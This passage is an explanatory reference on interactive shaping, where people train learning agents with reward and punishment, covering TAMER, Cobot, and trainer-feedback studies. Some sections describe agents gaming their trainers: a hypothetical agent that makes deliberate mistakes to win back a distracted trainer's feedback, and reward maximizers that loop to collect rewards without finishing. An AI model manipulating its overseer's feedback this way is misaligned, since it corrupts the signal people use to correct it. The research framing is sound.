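# How Learning Agents and Their Human Trainers Change Each Other During Interactive Shaping

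## What happens when a person trains an agent with reward and punishment?

In interactive shaping, a person trains a computer program by watching it and giving it reward and punishment as it acts. The program, or agent, uses these signals to estimate which actions the person approves of, and takes those actions more often. The person, called the trainer, does not need to write code or be able to do the task. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) require only that a trainer can observe the agent, judge the quality of its behavior and send a signal that a computer can turn into a number, such as a key press or a spoken "yes" or "no".

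The idea comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner developed shaping, in which the trainer first rewards rough approximations of the wanted behavior, then closer ones. Engineers borrowed it in the early 2000s for robotic and simulated dogs, and for Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, whose users could reward or punish it with typed commands. In artificial intelligence, "shaping" also refers more narrowly to methods that add a signal to the reward an agent already gets from its environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes feedback from a human observer as shaping "in its original behavioural sense", which is the sense used here.

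Unlike a programmed source of reward, a human trainer reacts to the learner. A trainer who sees steady progress may stop giving feedback, or may start to punish a move they praised ten minutes earlier. The agent's behavior therefore affects the reward it learns from.

### Agents, states, actions and rewards

Interactive shaping takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical reward. Tetris, used in several of the main experiments, can illustrate the terms. In this computer game, pieces of different shapes fall one at a time onto a board. The player tries to fit them into complete horizontal lines, which then disappear, and the game ends when the stack grows too high for another piece.

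The *state* is the situation the agent faces. In the Tetris experiments, it is the arrangement of blocks on the board and the falling piece. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, here choosing where the piece will come to rest; the program works out the turns and sideways moves. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. A *reward* is a number the agent receives that indicates how good its latest step was.

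A reinforcement learner usually tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, which raises the question of how much a later reward should count. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), settles this with a number from 0 to 1. If r₀ is the reward for the present action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it, the agent tries to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for about 7.3 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, future rewards count for nothing, and the agent is called *myopic* because it considers only the reward for its current action.

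### The interactive shaping problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward as a function in code, which for Tetris might give one point per cleared line. Knox and Stone removed that function. In their version, an agent receives a sequence of state descriptions and must choose an action at each one. A human trainer watches, understands a performance measure that the experimenters fixed in advance, and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers that correlate with the trainer's judgment of what the agent has just done. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, as scored by the performance measure, from that information alone.

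The agent therefore has to do well on a measure it cannot observe. That measure may be the number of lines cleared, but the agent gets no points for clearing lines. It gets only the trainer's opinion of its placements, and only when the trainer chooses to give one.

Researchers have not always defined the agent's goal in the same way. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, describe a problem that is otherwise the same, but define the goal as finding a policy that maximizes the person's expected long-term feedback. The difference matters when the agent can increase its feedback without doing the task better, because it might then succeed by this definition but fail by the first.

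### TAMER, and how people train a Tetris agent

Knox and Stone address the problem with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assume that the trainer has in mind a function H(s, a) that gives a level of approval for each action *a* in each state *s*. The agent cannot see H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, from the feedback it receives.

After the agent places a piece, the trainer may press a key, and the program turns any presses into a number *h*. If *h* is not zero, the program calculates the error in its estimate, h − Ĥ(s, a), and shifts the estimate a little toward *h*. If *h* is zero, it changes nothing, since a silent trainer may have looked away or may have quit because the agent already plays well enough. The agent then chooses the placement for the next piece with the highest predicted feedback, which is called the *greedy action*.

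Suppose Ĥ is +2 for laying a long piece flat across the stack and +1 for standing it upright in a gap at the edge. The agent lays it flat. The trainer presses the negative key twice, so *h* is −2 and the error is −4. The update lowers the prediction for that placement and for others that change the board in similar ways. After a few such punishments, the prediction falls below +1 and the agent tries the gap. Knox and Stone found that their agents usually needed no other exploration, because the trainer could push the agent off a bad choice by punishing it.

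TAMER ignores future reward because, Knox and Stone argue, the trainer already considers an action's later effects. In Tetris, a coded reward for cleared lines gives no immediate sign that a placement has buried a hole, so the learner must discover over many games that holes reduce the number of lines it clears later. A person sees the hole at once and punishes the placement. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces now but that the trainer knows will end badly. If the trainer has already thought ahead, the agent can treat the feedback as a judgment of the action itself. On the website that accompanies their paper, Knox and Stone explain how to turn a standard reinforcement learner into a TAMER agent by setting γ to 0, replacing the coded reward with the human signal, skipping the update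 when there is no signal, and always taking the greedy action.

The argument depends on how good the trainer's foresight is. Knox, Glass and colleagues note in *How humans teach agents* that a trainer's assessment is based on an understanding of the task that may be flawed and will probably improve with time.

In the TAMER Tetris experiments, undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin watched the agent play on a screen and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. Repeated presses strengthened the signal, so the feedback on any placement was a whole number from −4 to +4. The pace of the game suits this method because the trainer can judge where one piece landed while the next is falling. In a faster task, such as steering a simulated car that acts about every 150 milliseconds, a person cannot direct feedback at a single action, so TAMER has to divide the credit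 among the actions of the last fraction of a second.

The agent describes each placement with 46 numerical features, such as column heights and the number of holes, and learns a weight for each feature. One key press from the trainer can therefore change its predictions for boards it has never encountered.

The first results were promising but came from a small study. Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and counted only each person's third run, after two for practice. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The closest comparable learner without a human trainer cleared 5 lines at that stage and needed 120 games to reach 50. Human feedback helped agents learn quickly, but other methods eventually played far better, with one clearing more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games.

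A score from live training reflects both the agent's skill and what the trainer is doing at the time. Knox, Glass and colleagues also saved the learned predictions at regular intervals and had each frozen copy play 20 games without feedback. The average number of lines per game is the agent's *offline performance*, the fairest measure of what the training achieved.

### Why a person's feedback can change when coded reward does not

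An agent's actions always determine which rewards it collects, but under a coded reward function they don't affect the rule that assigns those rewards. If clearing a line earns one point in the first game, it earns one point in the thousandth, however well the agent has been playing. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between the agent and its environment partly on this basis. They place the calculation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily.

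A human trainer is also separate from the agent, but the agent's behavior can influence the trainer, who is watching it. Even the instructions that Knox and Stone gave their Tetris trainers made feedback depend on how the agent behaved. They suggested that if the agent was not doing something the trainer wanted, the trainer should punish more often and reward less often until it did, then reward that action heavily. The version sent to students and researchers in artificial intelligence added that anyone bored because the agent was too good and never lost could speed up the game and stop giving feedback. A trainer who followed this advice would reward the same placement differently at different points in the session, and a very good agent might get no reward.

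Knox, Fasel and Stone call a person's feedback function "a moving target". They observed that trainers seldom have one exact policy in mind. Trainers accept a range of play as good enough, and the range can widen when they get bored or narrow when the agent does better than expected. The Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind most reinforcement learning, does not allow for such changes because it requires a fixed specification. A process whose reward rule changes is strictly a different process. Adding the trainer's state of mind to the model's state would mean specifying the person's attention and thought processes, which Knox, Fasel and Stone considered an insurmountable problem.

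They offered the moving target as an untested conjecture, and later evidence supports at least part of it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an online experiment in which people's choice of positive or negative feedback for a virtual dog depended on how well the dog had behaved in earlier rounds.

TAMER partly allows for this. Its learning method keeps adjusting to new data, so Ĥ can follow a trainer whose judgments drift. But Ĥ takes only the state and the action as inputs. The agent can learn that a placement now earns less reward than before, but it cannot represent that its own earlier play caused the change.

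### The amount and the content of feedback

Human feedback can change in amount and in content, which Knox, Glass and colleagues call frequency and quality. The amount is how often the trainer responds and for how long. The content is whether the trainer rewards or punishes a given placement, and how strongly. For a TAMER agent, the amount determines how many examples it has to learn from, and the content determines what it learns from them. If the trainer stops giving feedback, the agent's policy stops changing, but if the content of the feedback changes, the agent keeps learning toward a different policy.

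A trainer can give feedback often without much thought, or rarely but with great care. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, defines engagement by the duration of training and the number and frequency of feedback signals. All of these measure amount, so an agent that increases engagement has not necessarily obtained better teaching.

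A trainer and an agent are *co-adapting* when the feedback changes in either respect because of what the agent does, and the agent changes because of the feedback. For example, trainers might press less because the agent now plays well. If they press less after half an hour only because they are tired, that is not co-adaptation, since the same drop would have occurred with any other agent. A decline in feedback alone therefore does not show whether co-adaptation has occurred. Co-adaptation does not require that the agent benefit from its effect on the trainer, or that anyone intend that effect.

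### Designed, learned and planned influence

An agent's behavior can come to affect its trainer in three ways, and the difference bears on how much a designer should worry.

*Designed influence* is behavior that a programmer builds into an agent because of its expected effect on people. For example, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed a Tetris agent to choose worse placements when its trainer gave feedback less often. The agent did not learn this behavior and could not change it.

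*Learned influence* arises when feedback reinforces a behavior that happens to affect the trainer. For example, if a Tetris agent can play a short tune after placing a piece, and its trainer tends to press the positive key on hearing it, the agent's reward predictions for placements with a tune will rise until it plays the tune nearly every time. The agent does this without any representation of the trainer's mood. Even a myopic agent can learn it, because the extra reward comes immediately.

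*Planned influence* requires more of the agent, which must estimate how an action will alter later feedback and choose the action for that reason. For example, a Tetris agent might make a poor placement and accept a punishment now because it predicts that the mistake will bring a distracted trainer back and earn more reward over the next twenty pieces. A fully myopic agent has no reason to do this, since it ignores later feedback when choosing an action. Knox, Glass and colleagues raise the possibility of an agent that predicts the effects of its actions and acts to increase the trainer's feedback, but the agent in their experiment only followed its programmed rule.

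The trainer may not be able to tell these cases apart, because a poor placement looks the same on the screen whatever caused it. A researcher can check whether someone programmed the behavior, whether it became more common as people rewarded it, and whether it depends on a prediction of future feedback. The rest of this reference uses these checks to determine which kind of influence each experiment shows.

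## Why do people give less feedback as an agent improves?

Trainers typically give an agent plenty of feedback at first and much less later. They may be satisfied with the agent, which usually improves over the same period, but they may equally be bored or tired, or have left the room. Cobot's developers faced this ambiguity in 2000, and later experiments have only partly resolved it.

### Cobot's falling reward

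Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat room in LambdaMOO that usually held between five and twenty users. *Cobot* describes how Isbell, Shelton and colleagues added a reinforcement learner to the agent on May 10, 2000, and recorded the results until October 10.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"), or introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it. It had four ways to start a conversation. It could announce that it wanted to discuss sports or politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or political section of the *Boston Globe*. It could also use either a noun phrase or a verb phrase from the recent chat to begin a "roll call", a word game in which one user announces a phrase and everyone who agrees joins in.

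Cobot learned from typed rewards and punishments and, with less weight, from gestures that people already used on each other, such as a hug or a spank. It credited feedback to its most recent action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, so, unlike a TAMER agent, it was not myopic. Cobot still answered users' questions, as it had before the experiment, and when someone rewarded an answer, the learner wrongly credited whichever of the nine actions it had chosen last.

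Isbell and colleagues trained a separate learner for each user instead of one on everyone's feedback, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of the people present. They gave three reasons. First, users' tastes differed so much that a shared learner would have wasted time learning that identity mattered. Second, fewer than 700 training examples arrived each month, and a shared learner would have had to track which of some 250 people were in the room. Smaller learners could change sooner, which mattered because users who saw no effect from their training would lose interest in giving any. Third, the researchers expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved toward everyone else.

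Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 learned actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, while one, identified as User M, responded 594 times.

A rising average reward is the usual sign of successful reinforcement learning, but Cobot's average fell, both for users as a whole and for User M and User S, two of its most active trainers. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006), by Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, also plots the amount of feedback regardless of sign, which fell too. This helps to rule out the explanation that users had simply come to dislike what Cobot did. In that case, they would have replaced rewards with punishments, and the total amount of feedback could have stayed the same while the average dropped.

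Isbell and colleagues give boredom as one of two reasons why average reward was a poor measure of success. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. The researchers base this on their own experience as users and on the history of other objects in LambdaMOO, and concede that it is hard to quantify. The learners did pick up one related pattern in User O, who especially disliked roll calls when there had been several already or when Cobot repeated the same one.

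The other reason is that once Cobot behaved as a user wished, the user was satisfied and felt no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake. The evidence comes from Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned and who gave feedback less often as the months went by.

The researchers compared the rewards each person gave with the resulting policy to show that Cobot had learned people's preferences. A learner with no preferences would choose each of the nine actions 11% of the time. User M's learner chose roll calls 99% of the time, and User S's chose comments on the room 38% of the time. For both users, the actions ranked in nearly the same order by reward as they did in the learned policy. Cobot's behavior also moved toward User M's tastes when User M came into the room and returned to a more even mix afterward. For the vast majority of users, however,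 the learned policy stayed close to random choice, probably because they gave too little feedback to reveal a preference.

These comparisons show that Cobot learned from its most dedicated trainers, but not why those trainers gave less feedback. Cobot suited Users M and S, but they had also had five months to grow tired of it. Separating these two explanations would have required a second Cobot that never learned, and Isbell and colleagues note that nobody could replicate an experiment in a live community of this kind.

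### Teachers and critics

A laboratory experiment on Tetris tested one version of the satisfaction explanation. Knox and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would "satisfice aggressively", cutting their feedback sharply once the agent seemed good enough. If so, researchers might have to mislead trainers to get enough feedback. A competing hypothesis was that knowing they were teaching would make people pay more attention, give more feedback and train better agents.

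In this critique experiment, 27 participants knew the agent was learning from them. Another 30 believed they were judging a recording, but their feedback also trained an agent. The researchers counted feedback over nine intervals of 80 placements each and measured every agent's offline performance after each interval.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, so Knox and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of possible differences. It was 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance at the end of training, so the data fit "no difference" more than four times as well. Researchers commonly treat a Bayes factor above 3 as substantial evidence.

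This counts against the idea that people give less feedback because they see themselves as teachers whose pupil has learned enough, since someone judging a recording has no pupil. But the experiment changed only what people believed about their feedback. Both groups watched an agent that was learning, and a critic may get just as tired as a teacher of approving one good placement after another. Testing whether good play itself makes people give less feedback would require agents that differ in how well they play.

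How often trainers give feedback also seems to depend partly on how the experimenter describes the job. Participants in the experiment gave feedback so often that the researchers reworded the instructions for their next study. They had first told people to press a key if the agent made a good or bad move. In the next study, they told people to press a key if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the agent. Trainers in that study who had almost the same agent as the earlier teaching group gave less feedback than that group did. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the groups came from different studies.

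### The fall-off in a large study

The largest study of TAMER took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), the first report on the study, lists 209 adults and 352 children. Groups of up to four, usually family or friends, sat in the same room, and each person trained their own agent for up to 15 minutes. They pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1.

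The researchers varied whether visitors saw a leaderboard ranking the members of their group by their agents' latest scores, and whether they were told to smile or frown as they pressed the keys. The facial expressions were supposedly a second channel of feedback, but the agents learned only from the keys. Combining the two variables gave four conditions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the 498 visitors who remained after exclusions.

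In all four conditions, feedback increased early in training and then "decreased dramatically". Earlier Tetris studies had found the same pattern, including among trainers who saw extra displays of the agent's progress or uncertainty. The leaderboard did not prevent the decline, although in the 2015 report visitors with a leaderboard gave slightly more feedback in total than the control group (p = 0.05). The leaderboard may have had a larger effect on the agents. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (2016), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report that competition improved their learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most.

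Li and colleagues suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons. Their results give some reason to doubt that satisfaction is the whole explanation, because the agents did not improve steadily while feedback declined. Offline scores rose quickly and then dropped in the middle of training. Visitors had first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Many then moved on to harder behavior, such as collecting mushrooms, which earns nothing and meant teaching Mario to stop and turn back. The score only roughly reflects visitors' satisfaction, since someone who wanted mushrooms might have been delighted despite a lower score. Visitors could also quit before the 15 minutes were up, so part of the decline in feedback may reflect people who had stopped training.

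Newer studies seldom measure the decline itself. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined 20 studies of robots that learn from people, published between 2020 and 2025. The most common measure of feedback, recorded in eight of the studies, was the total number of data points, which cannot show whether a trainer responded evenly or gave nearly everything in the first few minutes. The review lists only one study that evaluated the timing of feedback. About half of the 20 were also pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. The evidence for a decline is fairly strong, but most of it comes from short sessions with games and from one online community a quarter of a century ago.

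### What silence means to a learner

A trainer may give no feedback because they approve of the action, have lost interest or have stepped away, and the agent receives the same silence in each case. The action may also be hard to judge, or the trainer may be with other people. Isbell and colleagues speculated that User B tended to ignore Cobot when many of his friends were around.

Misreading a trainer's silence can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose a Tetris agent predicts a reward of +2 for a good placement and +1 for a mediocre one, and its trainer, now satisfied, stops responding. If the agent treated silence as a reward of 0 and moved its prediction halfway toward each new signal, its prediction for the good placement would fall to +1 after one silence and +0.5 after the next. It would then switch to the mediocre placement. TAMER avoids this by skipping silent steps, but it also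 learns nothing when silence does mean something.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) studied this lost information with 26 people who judged the moves of a Pac-Man character. They were silent for 30% of the moves on average, even though the character paused after each move to give them time. They were watching recordings of games that the experimenters had played, so their silence could not have been a response to a learner's progress. People evidently give no feedback on some moves whether or not an agent is improving.

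The method in this study, policy shaping, treats each key press as a judgment that an action is right or wrong. It assumes that a person's judgment is correct with probability C, which the researchers set at 0.7. If Δ is the number of positive judgments of an action minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With no judgments, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. One positive press raises it to 0.7, and one negative press lowers it to 0.3. If a program ignores silence, its estimate stays at 0.5. If it counts a single silence as approval, the estimate rises to 0.7, and if it counts that silence as criticism, the estimate falls to 0.3.

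One remedy is to tell people what their silence will mean. After an open-ended round, Cederborg and colleagues told half of the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They then used each person's feedback to guide a learner through 1,000 games. On one of the two boards, the average score was 354 with no teacher, 413 with feedback from the open-ended round, 410 when people had been told that silence meant criticism, and 371 when they had been told that it meant approval. The other board gave the same order with smaller gaps. People who believed silence meant approval may have stopped confirming reasonably good moves, which left the learner with fewer positive examples. With only 13 people in each group, the result is tentative, but it suggests that telling trainers their silence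 means approval makes their feedback less useful.

Another approach is to infer the meaning of silence from the way a person trains. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm by Loftin and colleagues that treats feedback as the product of a teaching strategy. Silence suggests an error if the trainer rewards correct moves and ignores the rest, but success if the trainer only punishes errors. In Loftin and colleagues' experiments, agents that made such inferences learned faster than agents that treated feedback as a number. The learning method in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* assumes that feedback for the best action starts positive and shrinks to zero as the agent comes to choose that action every time, which is closer to what Isbell and colleagues saw. This assumption fits a trainer who gives less feedback because they are satisfied, but it gives the agent no way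 to recognize when a trainer is bored.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or speak to it, so the robot can learn from the options the person passed over. Silence could also count as a choice, provided that the robot knows the person was watching.

A camera might supply that knowledge. In the museum study, Li and colleagues trained a program to tell from a visitor's face whether a key press was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time in the control condition and 78% when visitors had a leaderboard and were told to use their faces, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. But the program used only the two seconds around each key press, so it is untested on people who have stopped pressing keys, which is when an agent would most need it.

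A designer could avoid silence by prompting the trainer for feedback. Coroiu and colleagues compared prompted and volunteered feedback in a virtual-reality test of how a robot should move around a person. The volunteered feedback was more accurate, in that it better matched how safe people later said they had felt.

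## Do trainers change what they count as good as the agent improves?

A trainer may start punishing behavior they used to reward. Their standard (the level or kind of behavior they currently require before approving) might change in this way for at least three reasons.

Suppose a trainer rewards a Tetris agent in the first game for a placement that leaves one hole, then punishes the same placement in the tenth. The trainer may be *rewarding progress*, because leaving one hole used to be better than the agent's usual play and is now worse. They may be *teaching the next step*, having wanted no holes from the start but accepted one while the agent learned to keep the stack low. Or they may be *discovering what they want*, having had no opinion about holes until they watched the agent lose a game because of them.

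An agent that learns only from the numbers cannot tell these cases apart, although they call for different reactions. If the trainer has just discovered that holes are bad, the agent should discard the old praise. If the trainer was rewarding progress, the old praise meant "better than before", and an agent that took it as approval of the hole misread it from the beginning.

### The same step from a dog with a different past

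The most direct evidence of a shifting standard comes from the dog-training experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without walking on green tiles. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them how each kind of dog behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

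After every step, the person set a slider between −50 and 50. The scale ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats. Each dog made three trips to the goal, following a script regardless of the feedback. It behaved as its label suggested on the first two trips, and every dog took the alright route on the third. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third trip, so everyone was judging the same step from the same tile.

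| Dog's first two trips | What the third trip amounted to | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback on the improved dog differed significantly from feedback on each of the other two (p < 0.01), but feedback on the unchanged and declining dogs did not differ significantly. Individual ratings varied widely within each group, and the average reward for the improved dog was only just statistically significant, so the evidence that feedback differed between groups is stronger than the evidence that people reward improvement. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had watched only two short trips before the one that counted.

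The researchers propose that people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner currently does. They express this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows that policy from state *s*. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behavior and negative when it is worse.

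This formula correctly predicts a positive rating for the dog that improved and a negative one for the dog that declined. But it predicts a rating of zero for the dog that repeated its usual detour, because Q and V are equal when an agent does what it always does. People punished that dog, on average at least as harshly as the one that got worse, so they were not comparing it only with its own past. They may also have compared it with the shortest route, which they knew was the goal. Or they may have thought that two rounds of feedback had taught the dog to drop the detour, so that repeating it seemed worse than making no progress. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and the researchers had announced each dog's ability in advance.

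### Reward as a message

People's expectations about what punishment does may explain why they would punish a dog that is on its way to the goal. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested two possibilities in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). A trainer might use reward as reinforcement, an incentive that the learner wants and will work to collect, or as communication, a sign from which the learner works out what the trainer has in mind. A toddler who gets candy for using the toilet could conclude that this is a good way to get candy, or that using the toilet must be right because their parents approved.

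Both kinds of learner often end up doing the same thing. Ho and colleagues separated them with a pattern called a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that brings the learner back to where it began with more reward than punishment. If F₀, F₁ and so on are the feedback for each step around the loop, the cycle is positive when

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … > 0

Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step toward the house. If the dog takes each biscuit to mean "right way", it will walk in. But if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep stepping back and forward again and never reach the door. An owner who thinks of biscuits as incentives should avoid creating this loop, or remove it once the dog exploits it, while one who thinks of them as messages has no reason to notice it.

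The experiments used a virtual yard of nine tiles. The dog began at the lower left and had to follow a path up and across to the house at the upper right, while staying out of four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (a few treats). The ratings from 36 of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle, judged partly by their own answers about which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would welcome. On average, a dog that walked up the path, across, and back to the start through the garden would have collected 1.2 more in reward than in punishment.

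The result held whether the feedback was physical, such as a biscuit, or verbal, such as "Good dog!" Ho and colleagues gave 40 people only physical feedback to choose from, and 36 of them created such cycles. Of another 40 people who could choose only verbal feedback, 35 did.

In the second set of experiments by Ho and colleagues, trainers gave smaller rewards for correct steps along the path as the dog improved. Each trainer trained one dog, which followed a script from random wandering to perfect behavior. After two perfect days, the average reward was about 0.65, somewhat above the 0.5 that stood for praise. In a longer version, after seven perfect days, it was about 0.43. This decline doesn't fit the simplest model of communication that Ho and colleagues describe, in which reward means "right" and punishment means "wrong", whatever the learner already knows.

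If feedback is a form of communication, this decline makes sense, because a learner gains little from being told what it already knows. Ho and colleagues also point to earlier research on praise. People took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability, but the pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did. Praise for an easy task then suggested that the teacher expected little of them, and criticism suggested that the teacher thought they could do better. Ho and colleagues note that their model would need to include the trainer's belief about the learner's competence to reproduce this reversal. A smaller reward for the same step could then signal that the trainer now takes the step for granted.

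An agent that treats reward as a fixed score would instead learn that the step had become less valuable. TAMER has this weakness, although it avoids the loop. *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho's earlier account of the same experiments, shows why the loop disappears. A myopic agent chooses the same actions whether it tries to maximize feedback or treats it as a message, so it has no reason to walk in circles for later rewards. It can still start to avoid a correct action whose reward has shrunk, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports a case in which a robot trained with TAMER unlearned behavior for this reason.

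The evidence that people use rewards to communicate has limits. After seven days of perfect behavior, the loop through the garden no longer gave a net reward reliably above zero, which a trainer using rewards as incentives would also want. Ho and colleagues reply that other rewarding loops may have remained, and that a trainer trying to remove this one could have done so much sooner. They also concede that people may use rewards as both communication and incentives. If biscuits and shocks were arbitrary signs, people could just as easily use a shock to mean "correct", but they are unlikely to do so.

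### What trainers notice about a learner

Trainers can adjust their standards only to what they believe about the learner. Ho and colleagues asked people at the end of each day how able their dog was and how much it had improved since the day before. Ratings of ability followed the dog's true skill very closely (average correlation 0.95), but ratings of improvement followed the true changes less closely (0.44). The longer version gave similar figures. This makes a standard based purely on progress a little less plausible, since trainers judged progress less accurately than ability. They may instead judge each action against their sense of the dog's current ability.

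People also notice progress when they only watch. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, interviewed nine people as they watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake, and then ran an online study with 34 others. The online participants watched clips from the early, middle and late stages of training as a robot learned to clean a room without breaking the furniture and a robot arm learned to push a box of medicine to a patient. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose in step with its actual performance.

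Their accounts of how the robots learned were more questionable. People described the robots in terms of goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning, much as they would describe a person. When they explained the robots' decisions, they mentioned expected outcomes 90 times (for instance, that the robot was calculating a path to the dirt) and random or trial-and-error choices 49 times. The cleaning robot stored a value for each move on each tile and usually took the move with the highest value, without calculating a path. In the interviews, people also inferred that the program on the lake wanted to reach the exit safely, although nothing in its reward described safety.

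Such beliefs could affect a trainer's standard. A trainer who thinks a robot knows where the vase is may punish a collision that they would excuse if they thought it was still exploring. This is a guess, because the participants watched without giving feedback. Hilpert and colleagues also sorted the answers into themes without checking whether independent coders would agree.

A separate question is whether trainers notice how an agent uses their feedback. In their third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train six kinds of learner that responded to feedback. Two kinds treated feedback as a message, and four tried to collect as much reward as possible. The learner appeared to some people as a dog and to others as a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they taught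 the whole task much more often to learners that treated feedback as a message. The reward maximizers tended to loop around collecting rewards without finishing.

The trainers could see this happening, yet they did not reduce the rewards for steps along the path any more than other trainers did. In the first version of the experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to the reward maximizers that planned ahead. The task was possible, since simulated trainers taught all six learners with a simple scheme that gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for leaving the path or going backward.

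The looping dog exploited its trainer's feedback without influencing the trainer's standard. These agents valued future reward, but they treated the feedback on each move as fixed and never chose an action for its effect on the trainer's later judgments, so this was not planned influence as this reference defines it. The example does show that people can keep rewarding behavior they do not want, which matters when a learner can also plan to influence its trainer.

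Letting trainers see the learner's internal state does not seem to change much. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, had 749 people train virtual dogs in a task that required trainers to change their standard. The dog started next to a door at the right-hand end of a row of four tiles and had to learn to walk right from every tile. It learned only about tiles it visited, so a trainer who rewarded it for going straight through the door would not teach it what to do on the tiles farther away. The best strategy was to discourage the correct step at first, so that the dog moved to the far left, and then reward every step back.

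All participants could see the dog's current preferences on a display called a "brain scanner". For about half, the display also changed as they moved the feedback slider, showing what a reward would do to the dog's preferences before they gave it. They did not know the dog's learning rule. The preview had no reliable effect on how often people succeeded (p = 0.42), though those who succeeded with it needed slightly fewer steps on average.

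The type of learner mattered more. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher who knew the learning rule could train all six types equally quickly, in about 11 steps on this task, so any difference between the types must come from how well they fit the way people teach. People did best with a myopic learner that gave 90% of the weight to the newest feedback, training about half of these dogs successfully. They succeeded with fewer than a quarter when the same learner had a discount factor of 0.9. They also did poorly, at 26% to 33%, with two learners that treated feedback as a message, the kind that Ho and colleagues had found easiest to train.

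A likely reason is that these two learners were slow to discard old feedback. Suppose a trainer punishes a move five times with −1 to drive the dog away from the door, then rewards the same move once with +1. The myopic learner's estimate rises from about −1 to 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so it no longer avoids the move. A learner that adds up all its feedback goes from −5 to −4, and one that averages it goes from −1 to about −0.67, so both still avoid the move. If a trainer's standard changes, the best learner may be one that replaces old feedback with new.

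Chuang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of feedback mattered. They shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for each move from each tile, then used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs per person. None of the simulated dogs learned the task, so the order in which people had changed their feedback during training was evidently useful. But the task rewarded such changes. The result shows that trainers can change their standard when they have to, but gives little evidence about whether they do so when a fixed standard would work.

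### Finding out what one wants

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people what the agent should learn. Outside the laboratory, trainers often don't have a complete idea of what good behavior is, and watching the agent helps them form one.

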